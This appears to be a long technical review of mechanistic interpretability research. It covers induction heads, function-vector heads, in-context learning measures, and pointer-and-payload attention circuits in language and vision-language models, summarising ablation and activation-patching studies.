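Exact copying cannot explain how a model translates or classifies from examples, so Olsson and colleagues proposed a looser version of the circuit for large models. The same heads that complete "A B … A" with B would also find earlier tokens that resemble A, and raise the probability of tokens similar to those that followed. Such a head could translate a sentence word by word by finding the matching word in the other language and raising the probability of a translation of the word after it. The evidence came from 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters.

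"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" first presents evidence that induction heads form at the same time as in-context learning improves sharply. It measures in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th, averaged over 10,000 texts. Later work calls this the token-loss difference. Early in training, the difference was below 0.15 nats (units of loss based on natural logarithms). It rose to about 0.4 nats between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and stayed there for the rest of training. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the training loss showed a visible bump. One-layer models did not form induction heads or show the rise in in-context learning.

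The changes in individual predictions also looked like induction. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a model became much better at finishing the repeated phrase "The Dursleys". It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Changing the architecture moved both events together. With the altered keys described earlier, the improvement appeared even in one-layer models and came sooner than usual in two-layer models.

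The strongest evidence that induction heads explain in-context learning came from ablation. In small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of the difference in loss between early and late tokens. Removing most other heads increased this difference, probably because it impaired ordinary prediction and so left more tokens late in the text that copying could help predict. Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their large models, which would have required much more compute.

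For large models, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gives examples of heads that match loosely. One is the translation head mentioned earlier. Another, in the 13-billion-parameter model, was tested on lines such as "April fish" and "grey bird", each followed by a number for its category. After "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish", which has the same pattern of month and animal, rather than to "grey bird", which shares a word. On similar problems it put about 65% of its attention on the right lines. It also passed the usual test for induction heads on random tokens.

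Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence:

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with multilayer perceptrons | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Olsson et al. also named the alternative they found most convincing. Large models have room for many other circuits that combine heads from different layers, and those circuits might form during the same period of training as induction heads. Induction heads could then explain only a small part of the improvement in in-context learning.

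One of their results already suggested that the token-loss difference does not track few-shot accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on a task when the prompt includes a few examples. After the jump, the difference was about the same in every model, from two layers to 13 billion parameters. The larger models predicted better throughout, but gained most of their lead within the first ten tokens. Few-shot accuracy, however, rises strongly with model size, as Brown and colleagues had shown in 2020.

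### Finding function vectors

A prompt such as "hot: cold, tall: short, early:" calls for "late", which appears nowhere in it. To answer, a model has to work out that the task is to give the opposite. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that carry this information:

1. They ran a model on many prompts for one task and averaged each head's output at the last token.
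2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer demonstrated the task.
3. They ran the model on the shuffled prompts while replacing one head's output with its average from the first step.
4. They recorded how much this raised the probability of the correct answer, and averaged the result over prompts and tasks.

For a head $h$, the score is

$$S(h) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, P(y \mid \tilde{p},\; a_h := \bar{a}_h^{\,t}) - P(y \mid \tilde{p}) \,\right]$$

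where $\tilde{p}$ is a shuffled prompt for task $t$, $y$ is the correct answer, $a_h$ is the head's output and $\bar{a}_h^{\,t}$ is its average over intact prompts. The heads with the highest scores are the function-vector heads. Summing their average outputs for a task gives that task's function vector.

Todd and colleagues then added the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model, on prompts without examples. In the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, a vector from the top ten heads raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model answers correctly when given ten examples. Adding an average of the whole residual stream instead raised GPT-J's accuracy to only 9.5%, so the choice of heads matters.

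The antonym vector also works in ordinary sentences. GPT-J almost never continues 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means' with the opposite of x, but with the vector added, it does so 67.7% of the time.

An induction head copies a particular token, but a function vector is an average over many different questions, so it cannot contain the answer to the current one. Adding the vector in late layers has little effect, which suggests that later computation has to apply the task to the current question. At the end of a prompt, function-vector heads still attend mainly to the answers in the examples, as an induction head would. However, some function-vector heads do not show this pattern on other repeated text.

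There are also intermediate cases. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes heads that are wired like induction heads but carry a function such as "add one". *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) cites a large overlap between function-vector heads and the symbolic induction heads covered in the next section.

### Ablating one kind of head and keeping the other

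Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They ranked all heads by their induction score on repeated random tokens and by their function-vector score, and took the top 2% of each list. The two lists had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But the scores are correlated. In most models, the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors.

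An ablation study can overstate the importance of induction heads if some of them also have high function-vector scores. Yin and Steinhardt gave each model ten examples of a task and a new question, and replaced the outputs of selected heads with averages. Removing the top induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, as earlier studies had found, but some of the removed heads also had high function-vector scores. When the researchers left the top 2% of function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still caused a large drop. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the smallest model, but the difference between them grew with model size.

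The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. Their score measures a head's causal effect on few-shot answers, while the induction score only measures where a head attends on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads on 26 tasks and tested them on 19 others, which avoids reusing tasks but doesn't remove this difference between the scores. Sparing the top function-vector heads also counts any head with both roles as a function-vector head. The experiment is therefore good evidence that heads which only match and copy contribute little to few-shot accuracy in larger models, but it does not show that matching is irrelevant to the heads that do contribute.

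Ablating a group of heads together can also hide individual effects that cancel out. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) selected heads that respond to the labels in the examples and tested them on two families of labelling rules in three Pythia models. Some heads supported the correct label and others worked against it. Removing the opposing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule family. In one combination, removing the supporting heads lowered the correct label's lead by 0.25 nats, removing the opposing heads raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it almost unchanged. A group of induction heads with no net effect could also include heads that matter individually.

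Removing one induction head does not always impair a model much, even on a pure copying task. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) zeroed the head with the highest induction score in each of eight small open models and compared the damage with that from zeroing 24 random heads. The effect was clear in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but weak or not significant in the GPT-2 models. Removing the feed-forward block of the same layer did comparable or greater damage. In Pythia-70M, for example, removing the block lowered the copying score by 2.16, while removing the head lowered it by 1.41.

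The feed-forward block is much larger than one head, and removing it disturbs everything that later layers read, so this result does not mean that the block does the copying. Removing a single head may also understate its contribution, because backup heads can compensate for the loss. Even so, a drop in performance after removing a head does not show that the head is the main mechanism.

### Whether copying has to come first

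Induction heads might also matter for few-shot learning as a stage that training has to pass through. Yin and Steinhardt tracked seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept rising. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which then declined. The researchers found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

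Two conjectures could explain why some induction heads become function-vector heads during training. Induction may be a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the more effective function-vector mechanism, which then replaces it. This does not explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. Alternatively, the changing heads may combine induction with another mechanism, so their induction scores fall as their attention spreads over more uses. In that case, heads without any induction behaviour should matter less, but removing them does considerable harm. Both conjectures rest on correlations over time, and testing them requires changing how the model is trained.

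For *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1 billion parameters from scratch, but left out the loss on every token that an induction head could predict. If a pair of adjacent tokens had already occurred in the text, the second token of the repeated pair did not count toward the loss. The model still read these tokens but was not trained to predict them. This excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss. They call the method HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

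At the end of training, the HAPAX model was 66% less accurate than an ordinary model at copying a repeated sequence of random tokens. A control run shows that this drop came from which tokens were left out, not from the smaller amount of training signal. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model copied correctly 93.7% of the time, a model with the same number of randomly chosen tokens left out 93.5%, and the HAPAX model 13.3%.

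Şahin and colleagues then tested 34 tasks in which the model must come up with the answer itself, such as naming a country's capital, with five examples in each prompt. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the correct one often appears among the examples and a model can score well by copying it. The researchers therefore also ran a version in which the correct answer did not appear in any of the examples.

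| Task | Ordinary model | HAPAX | Ordinary model, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 29.6% | 42.3% | 30.7% | 42.3% |
| Present to past tense | 55.3% | 78.2% | 55.3% | 78.2% |
| Sentiment of a sentence | 64.6% | 17.4% | 2.7% | 36.8% |
| Topic of a news story | 32.7% | 5.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% |
| Average of 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The averages in the first two columns are nearly equal, but the models differ greatly on individual tasks. The HAPAX model was better at giving capitals and past tenses, where copying cannot help, and much worse at classification, where copying can help. The last two columns exaggerate its advantage. There are only two sentiment labels, so excluding the correct one leaves all five examples with the other label, which penalises any model that uses the labels. The capital and tense tasks are fairer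 evidence that a model with far less copying ability can learn such tasks from examples. Both models also became able to do so at about the same point in training.

The HAPAX model did not go through the abrupt change. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads at some point put over 80% of their attention on the right token in a repeated random sequence. Only one head in the HAPAX model did, and it developed gradually. Of the HAPAX model's ten best-matching heads, six made the correct token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model. Function-vector heads still formed, and ablation showed they still mattered for these tasks.

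Some matching remained even though training did not reward copying. Previous-token heads have other uses, such as joining the pieces of a word, and their output may be enough for later heads to match on. To test this, Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer containing previous-token heads in a partly trained model and inserted it into an untrained one. The untrained model's highest matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The effect is small, but it fits the earlier finding that random weights supply a weak version of the circuit.

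A stricter variant also excluded near-repeats, such as "National" with and without a leading space, leaving out 52.5% of the tokens in total. Copying accuracy fell by 89%, and average accuracy on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9%, or 12.8% with the answer excluded, both below the ordinary model's figures. The remaining copying ability may have been useful, or the model may have lost too much other training signal, as Şahin and colleagues think possible. The main comparison uses a single random seed, although two further seeds and a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

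### What the token-loss difference leaves out

Yin and Steinhardt repeated their ablations using the token-loss difference instead of few-shot accuracy, and the ranking reversed. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as model size increased. Much of the disagreement with the 2022 paper therefore comes from what each study measured. Olsson and colleagues had distinguished the two meanings of in-context learning and chosen the loss-based one because it is more general.

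Subtraction is one source of the discrepancy. If removing a head does equal damage at the 50th and 500th tokens, the token-loss difference does not change at all. The following numbers are invented:

| Model | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.00 | 2.60 | 0.40 |
| Without function-vector heads | 3.30 | 2.90 | 0.40 |
| Without induction heads | 3.05 | 2.80 | 0.25 |

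Here the function-vector heads matter more at both positions, yet only the induction heads affect the measure.

Real models show a similar pattern. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated both of Yin and Steinhardt's ablations in models with about 3 billion parameters and confirmed the reversal. They also removed 9% of the heads and measured the damage at each position in a text. Removing function-vector heads raised the loss early in the text and the damage then levelled off, whereas the damage from removing induction heads kept growing with position. In the ordinary transformer, function-vector heads still mattered more even for late tokens, although removing induction heads lowered the token-loss difference more.

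The measure also depends on how much of the text is repeated. A model can copy a token only if that token and the one before it have already appeared together, which is more likely at position 500 than at position 50. In the ordinary model of Şahin and colleagues, the token-loss difference jumped early in training, while in the HAPAX models it got worse. When they counted only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token, the jump disappeared from the ordinary model too, and the ordinary and HAPAX models no longer differed significantly. The sudden jump that Olsson and colleagues discovered is therefore good evidence that a model has learned to copy, but not that it has learned to infer tasks.

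### Copying words by meaning

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found that exact and loose copying mostly use different heads in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. The examples of translation and category matching had suggested that one head can do both.

Their test uses words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which a tokenizer may split into "w", "ax" and "wing". A head that copies token by token should promote "ax" only after "w" has appeared, while a head that copies the whole word should carry information about "ax" one step earlier. The researchers built prompts from random tokens followed by such a word, then repeated the random tokens and stopped where the word should come next. They inserted one head's output from this point into a run on a prompt where the word had not appeared earlier, and measured how much the probability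 of the word's second token rose. They use the term "concept induction heads" for heads with a large effect. To find token induction heads, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the effect on the next token.

The two scores were not correlated, and the top heads of each kind hardly overlapped. The two kinds also attended to different tokens. When about to copy "windowpane", which was split into "window", "p" and "ane", token induction heads attended to "window" and concept induction heads to the last token, "ane". The concept heads' behavior makes sense if models assemble the meaning of a word at its last token. A few heads showed signs of both patterns.

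Ablation separated the two routes in a task where models read a list of ten words and then continued a parallel list of translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. In Llama-2-7B, removing concept induction heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms but left exact copying intact. Removing token induction heads destroyed the model's ability to copy nonsense tokens but did not harm the tasks that depend on meaning. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, since either route can do it. The separation was weaker for single-token words, and ablating token heads gave less clear results in Pythia-6.9B.

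Without its top 32 token induction heads, a model tended to paraphrase a sentence it would normally repeat word for word. Llama-2-7B changed "in many cases" to "many times", and Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

The information that concept induction heads carry does not seem to be tied to one language. Feucht and colleagues took the heads' outputs while a model was translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, then inserted them while the model was processing a prompt that asked for a translation from Japanese into Chinese. The model answered with the Chinese word for "child", so in this case the heads supplied the meaning and the new prompt determined the language.

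This supports part of the 2022 hypothesis, since large models have heads that find an earlier item and copy it by meaning. But a score based on repeated random tokens is a poor way to find these heads, because random tokens have no word meanings to copy. Whether they count as induction heads depends on the definition, and many would not under the behavioural one that Olsson and colleagues used. There are signs that some concept heads, like some function-vector heads, develop from token induction heads. In OLMo-2-7B, some of the top concept heads had high token-copying scores earlier in training, but the pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

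### What remains of the claim

In small attention-only models, induction heads produce nearly all of the improvement in prediction between early and late tokens. No later result contradicts this original conclusion, and these models have little else that could produce the improvement.

In large models, induction heads still matter for repeating material in order. According to *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), ablating them in Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models weakened the models' tendency to follow an item from the prompt with the item that came next there. Ablating heads in only the upper or lower half of the layers had less effect than ablating the same number across all layers, so this ability does not depend on one part of the network.

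The pattern extends to speech. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports that in SpiritLM, a model of both speech and text, removing the heads that match best greatly reduces in-context learning, while removing random heads reduces it only slightly. Yin and Steinhardt's experiments suggest caution, because comparing against random heads cannot show whether the best-matching heads also carried task information.

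How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on how it was built. Kapl and colleagues compared their ordinary transformer with one that reuses a block of layers and one that started training with four layers and grew by duplicating them. When they removed larger numbers of induction heads, few-shot performance fell more in these two models than in the ordinary one. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads were descended from two heads in the original four layers. Function-vector heads still mattered more for few-shot performance in all three models, though by different amounts.

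Copying does not account for all of the improvement on late tokens. The HAPAX model also predicted later tokens better than earlier ones when copying could not help. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) is consistent with this. The team compared the internal features active while a model read matching English and French paragraphs. The overlap between the two languages was usually greater for the last sentence than for the first, while for unrelated paragraphs it was usually smaller. One explanation is that the model builds a fuller representation of the meaning as it reads, which would help it predict text that has not appeared before.

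The developmental claim is the hardest to judge. The HAPAX experiment is strong evidence that few-shot learning does not need the abrupt change or a large set of copying heads. But few-shot learning may still need some matching on earlier tokens, because leaving out the loss on copyable tokens only weakened that matching.

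## Retrieving a value and passing it to later computation

A function-vector head encodes a task, which later layers apply to the current question. A plain induction head's output goes straight to the logits. In several circuits in larger models, a head looks up a value by matching a label, as an induction head does, but another component then uses the value as an input.

This kind of routing takes four steps:

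1. At position $s$, earlier components write an address $a$ beside a payload $v$, so the residual stream there contains $a + v$.
2. At a later position $t$, the stream comes to contain a pointer $p$ that matches the address, which means that $p^\top W_{QK}\, a$ is well above the scores of other positions.
3. The head attends from $t$ to $s$ and adds $W_{OV}\, v$ to the stream at $t$.
4. A later component uses this vector for something other than raising the logit of a token. For example, a second head may use it as a query, so that its score for position $k$ includes $(W_{OV}\, v)^\top W^2_{QK}\, x_k$.

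The plain induction head has the first three steps. In the earlier example "s a b c a", the address is $e'_a$, the pointer is $e_a$ and the payload is $e_b$. The fourth step is missing because the payload only raises the logit of b. No component has to build the pointer, because it is the embedding of a repeated token.

Activation patching can show whether a vector holds a pointer to a value or the value itself, if the experimenter chooses the two texts well. Suppose the first text gives Ana's door code as 417 and Ben's as 902, with a question about Ana's code. The second gives Cleo's as 238 and Dan's as 651, with a question about Dan's. The experimenter copies the vector at the last position from the second run into the first.

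| What the copied vector holds | Answer to the first text |
|---|---|
| The code itself | 651 |
| A pointer to the second person | 902 |
| Nothing about the answer | 417 |

An answer of 902 is strong evidence of a pointer, because neither run would produce it alone. The test also narrows down the kind of address the pointer uses, since a pointer to the name "Dan" would have no match in the first text.

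### Induction heads that steer other heads

The first detailed case comes from GPT-2 Small. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied prompts of the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". The model prefers the right name to the repeated one 99.3% of the time, by 3.56 logits on average. The circuit has 26 heads, and its main chain runs as follows:

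1. Previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went".
2. At the second "John", induction heads attend to "went", while duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" itself. Both write a signal about where the first "John" stood.
3. At the last word, four "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and fetch this signal.
4. The signal enters the queries of three "name-mover" heads and lowers their attention to "John". They attend to "Mary" instead and copy the name to the output.

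An ordinary induction head at the second "John" would promote "went", and no later computation would use its output. In this circuit, the useful part of the head's output is a location, which later heads use to direct their attention away from that position.

To check what the induction and duplicate-token heads pass on, Wang and colleagues replaced their outputs with outputs from other sentences. When the position signal differed, the logit difference fell by at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. When the repeated name differed but its position did not, the effect was less than 8% of that drop. These heads therefore pass on the name's position and almost nothing about its identity. The S-inhibition heads also carry the name's identity, but it matters less. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, reports regression weights of 2.31 for the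 position signal and 0.99 for the name.

Later experiments suggest that the position signal mostly encodes whether the repeated name came before or after "and", rather than a position number. Substituting induction-layer outputs from a prompt with new names and extra filler text, but the same order around "and", preserved about 93% of the logit difference. Substituting outputs from a prompt that only changed "and" to "alongside" preserved about 43%.

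Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads write this signal. Two of the heads passed the behavioural test on repeated random tokens, but the researchers did not check the weights for matching and copying.

Their ablations also show that an account of this kind can miss a lot. Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because eight backup heads took over. The 26 heads alone reproduce 87% of the full model's logit difference. But when the researchers searched for groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, the two ended up 3.09 logits apart in the worst case, which is 87% of the full model's original logit difference.

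The rule "find the repeated name and avoid it" fails when both names occur twice. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) created such prompts by inserting "Mary was happy" after Mary and John go to the store and before John gives a drink. GPT-2 Small still assigns "Mary" a higher probability than "John" about 89% of the time. A new search on these prompts found all the original heads, with 92% overlap in the connections between them.

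The original circuit outperformed the full model on these prompts when run in isolation, with a logit difference of 2.72 against 2.12. With a third "Mary", the difference was 3.17 against 1.23. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers isolate a circuit, by replacing every connection outside it with an average. This cut the routes by which the second "Mary" could reach the duplicate-token and induction heads. Those heads could then mark only "John" as repeated, so the circuit favored the right answer because of the isolation method.

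### Copying one reference to both ends

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, describe a circuit that has to build its own pointer. Their stories have two characters who do not see each other's actions. For instance, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains. In Llama-3-70B, the proposed mechanism has two lookups, which the researchers call lookbacks:

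- **Binding lookback:** Each character, object and drink has an "ordering ID", a vector that marks it as the first or second of its kind. Attention copies the IDs of Carla and the cup to the position of "coffee", where they form the address. The payload beside them is the ID of the drink. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, attention also copies their IDs to the last position, where they form the pointer that fetches the drink's ID.
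- **Answer lookback:** The drink's ID now serves as a pointer to the drink itself, and attention fetches "coffee".

The binding lookback meets the full definition of routing because the payload it retrieves is the pointer for the next lookup. The answer lookback sends its payload to the output, as an induction head does.

The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of stories, using the same logic as the door-code example. In one pair, the original answer was "coffee" and the other story's answer was "tea". Copying the vector at the last position after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", so the vector held the drink there. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", which was in the same place in the original story as "tea" was in the other, so the vector held a pointer in those layers.

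Another experiment tests whether the address and the pointer hold copies of the same reference. If they do, swapping the ordering IDs at the characters and objects should change both together, so they should still match and the answer should stay the same. Holding the vectors at the drinks fixed during the swap should let only the pointer change, so the model should name the other drink. For changes between layers 20 and 34, the model switched to the other drink only when the vectors at the drinks were held fixed.

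Stories in which one character can watch the other give a similar result. Patching only the sentence about who can see whom changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and patching only the later tokens changed it after layer 31. Between these ranges, the answer changed only when both were patched. A mismatch between address and pointer should produce this pattern. It is less certain what this lookup fetches, and experiments with only two characters could not settle it.

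Prakash and colleagues argue that lookbacks differ fundamentally from induction heads. In an induction circuit, a token passes information only to the position after it, whereas in a lookback the model copies the same reference both to where the payload is and to where a later computation uses it.

Induction heads and lookbacks get the pointer from different places, but attention uses it in the same way. An induction head needs no second copy because the text already repeats the token. A lookback creates the second copy, so it can match on order, which the question doesn't state. The question does repeat Carla's name, though, so the model may first find her ID by matching the repeated word.

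### Several kinds of pointer at once

The labels "first" and "second" are enough to identify two characters, but longer lists are harder. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on texts such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about one person. They replaced the vector at the last position with the corresponding vector from a second text, designed so that each kind of pointer would lead to a different answer.

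Suppose the first text asks about Tim, and the second asks about Ann after saying that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea.

| Pointer in the copied vector | Answer to the first text |
|---|---|
| Positional: "the second pair" | jam |
| Lexical: "whatever goes with Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive: "the word pie" | pie |

One test gave Gemma-2 2B lists of 20 groups, each with three linked items instead of two. Near the start and end of the list, the answer depended almost entirely on position. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of answers, many of the others came from neighbouring groups, and the model relied more on the lexical and reflexive pointers. A formula combining all three reproduced the model's next-token probabilities with 95% agreement.

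The model needs the reflexive pointer when the question names the later word, as in "Who loves tea?". A position cannot attend to later ones, so the position of "Tim" cannot contain a label for "tea". The model has to find "tea", retrieve a pointer to "Tim" from that position, and follow it. The patch for this pointer gives the same answer as copying "pie" from the second text, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a separate test to distinguish the two.

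The lexical pointer is the closest of the three to ordinary induction. "Ann" is stored as an address alongside "ale", and a later "Ann" matches that address, so the model retrieves "ale". The main difference is that the two words need not be adjacent. A single model can therefore use something close to induction alongside pointers that work differently, and how much it relies on each depends on the position in the list.

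### Matching roles instead of tokens

In the next case, the payload is a role that different words can fill. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3-70B two examples of a pattern and an unfinished third. After "cup dog cup" and "sun ink sun", the sequence "jar map" should continue with "jar", because the pattern is ABA. With the pattern ABB, the answer would be "map". The model was right 95% of the time on random words, and three groups of heads do most of the work:

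1. At the last word of each example, *symbol abstraction heads* attend to the earlier copy of the same word. They write whether it was the first or second word, which amounts to the role A or B.
2. At the end of the prompt, *symbolic induction heads* attend to the last words of the examples and fetch the role that should come next.
3. *Retrieval heads* use that role as a query, find the word with this role in the unfinished example, and copy it.

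The symbolic induction heads meet the definition of routing because they fetch a role that determines where another group of heads attends.

To test for roles, the researchers paired "cup dog cup … jar map" with "dog cup cup … map jar". The paired examples end in the same word and both prompts call for "jar", but the first follows ABA and the second ABB. If patching from the second prompt into the first transfers only the role, the model should now answer the first with "map". Patching symbol abstraction heads or symbolic induction heads shifted the logits toward that answer. Ablating any of the three groups of heads quickly brought the probability of the right answer to zero, while ablating low-scoring heads in the same layers had a comparable effect only after almost all heads were ablated.

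Despite their name, symbolic induction heads are largely distinct from induction heads. Their scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with prefix matching on random tokens, against 0.82 with the function-vector score. The roles are also not fully abstract, because the outputs of the first two groups still contained some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues therefore describe the mechanism as approximate.

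### Retrieval heads, which the data define more loosely

Other research uses the term "retrieval head" for any head that copies from a long text. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) finds these heads with a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model must repeat a short statement hidden in a long document. Further-trained versions of a model, such as chat models, use the same retrieval heads as the original.

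At each step, a head counts as retrieving if the token it attends to most is part of the hidden statement and is also the token the model generates. This test measures only fetching and does not identify an address or a pointer. It favours direct copying over routing because the head must attend to the same token that the model generates.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied the test separately to every generated token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads met the criterion at a typical step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads met it at least once. The sets of heads that met it for neighbouring tokens had a Jaccard similarity (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either) of only 0.28.

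Lin and colleagues also compared the active heads with each model's 20 best retrieval heads overall. The similarity ranged from 0.18 to 0.46 across five models. This measure understates the overlap, because a small set can never score high against a larger one. At the average set sizes, the figures imply that roughly two thirds of the active heads are in the top 20. With the top 100 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity fell to 0.12, which the researchers take as evidence against a larger fixed pool. But sets of 13 and 100 heads cannot have a similarity above 0.13, so nearly all the active heads must be in the top 100. The active heads therefore change from token to token, but mostly within a stable group.

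Masking the heads active at each step damaged recall much more than masking the same number of top-ranked or random heads. In one test, accuracy fell from 100% to zero as the number of masked heads rose to 20. The comparison favours the active heads, because the researchers chose them by first running the step and checking which heads attended to the right token. Even so, the result shows that a fixed list of retrieval heads is a poor guide to which heads matter for a particular token.

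The model's final vector also predicts which heads will be active later. Its strongest correlation with their activity was 0.97 for the same step and 0.92 two steps later. Lin and colleagues interpret this as planning. A simpler explanation is that copying a statement takes several tokens, so any sign that copying is under way would also predict the next few steps.

### Relay heads between a question and an image

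The most detailed test of whether pointer and payload are separate used a vision-language model, which processes vectors for parts of an image along with text tokens. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of four panels, each with a letter inside a shape. The prompt asked "What is the letter inside the star?" and ended in "Answer:".

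At the word "star", 16 binding heads match the word against the image and write a pointer to the right panel. At the colon, 16 relay heads fetch this pointer. Then 32 gaze heads use it in their queries to attend to the panel and fetch the letter.

The experimenters paired prompts with different letters, different arrangements of the shapes and different questions. A copied answer, a copied pointer and a copied question would then each produce a different letter. They also patched each part of a head separately:

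| Part taken from the other run | Result | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Queries of eight heads at the shape word | Answers the other question | 81.0% |
| Image keys of eight heads at the shape word | Uses the other arrangement of shapes | 83.1% |
| Values read by the relay heads | Moves to the other run's panel | 87.5% |
| Queries of the relay heads | No change | 86.9% |
| Queries of the gaze heads | Moves to the other run's panel | 74.0% |
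| Image values read by the gaze heads | Gives the other run's letter at the same panel | 93.7% |

The relay heads thus carry the pointer, and the gaze heads use it as part of their query. Another test confirms that the pointer comes from the binding heads. The researchers changed only the binding heads' outputs in one run. In a second, otherwise untouched run, they let only the relay heads read the result. The answer moved to the new panel in 89.0% of cases.

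Blocking the relay heads from reading the text left 7.8% of answers intact, while blocking the same number of random heads from the same layers left 99.8% intact. This shows that the relay heads matter, but it doesn't show that they all read one pointer at one position. Blocking the colon from reading the shape word left 99.7% of answers intact, because the tokens in between also pass the pointer on. Blocking both routes left 25.3% intact.

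When the gaze heads' view of the image was blocked, the model still answered correctly 88.2% of the time, because tokens between the shape word and the colon already held the letter's identity. Blocking these tokens as well reduced accuracy to 2.6%. Gandikota and colleagues therefore call the gaze heads sufficient but not necessary. Patching shows that a route can carry the answer, but blocking is needed to find out whether the model has another route.

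It is less clear that the relay heads look up an address. The two prompts in each pair have the same length and differ in a single word, so the shape word is in the same place in both. Swapping the relay heads' queries and keys is therefore unlikely to change where they attend. They may match on something specific to the shape word, or they may attend to that part of the prompt whatever it contains. The binding heads are better evidence of matching, since changing the requested shape or its place in the image changes the panel they select.

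When several panels match, the model uses the same mechanism to track the last panel it listed, and this location helps determine what it looks up next. In one test, the researchers took a run that had listed letters from panels 2 and 4 and copied its vector at the last comma into another run that had not yet answered. In 98.4% of cases, the second run skipped its matches in panels 1, 2 and 3 and began with the first match after panel 4. The binding heads set the tracked location by matching each written letter to its panel. When they read image keys in which the letter had moved one panel to the right, the tracked location moved too in 84.2% of cases. It never moved when random heads were used instead.

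### Is the induction head a template?

These circuits resemble one another in their wiring, but they store very different things.

| Heads | Address | Payload | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain induction | Preceding token | Token | Raises a logit |
| Induction heads in the indirect-object circuit | Preceding token | Location of the first "John" | Steers name movers away |
| Binding lookback | Order of character and object | Order of the drink | Becomes the next pointer |
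| Symbolic induction | Probably the place within an example | Role A or B | Steers retrieval heads |
| Binding heads in Qwen3-VL | Shape in a panel | Location of the panel | Steers gaze heads |

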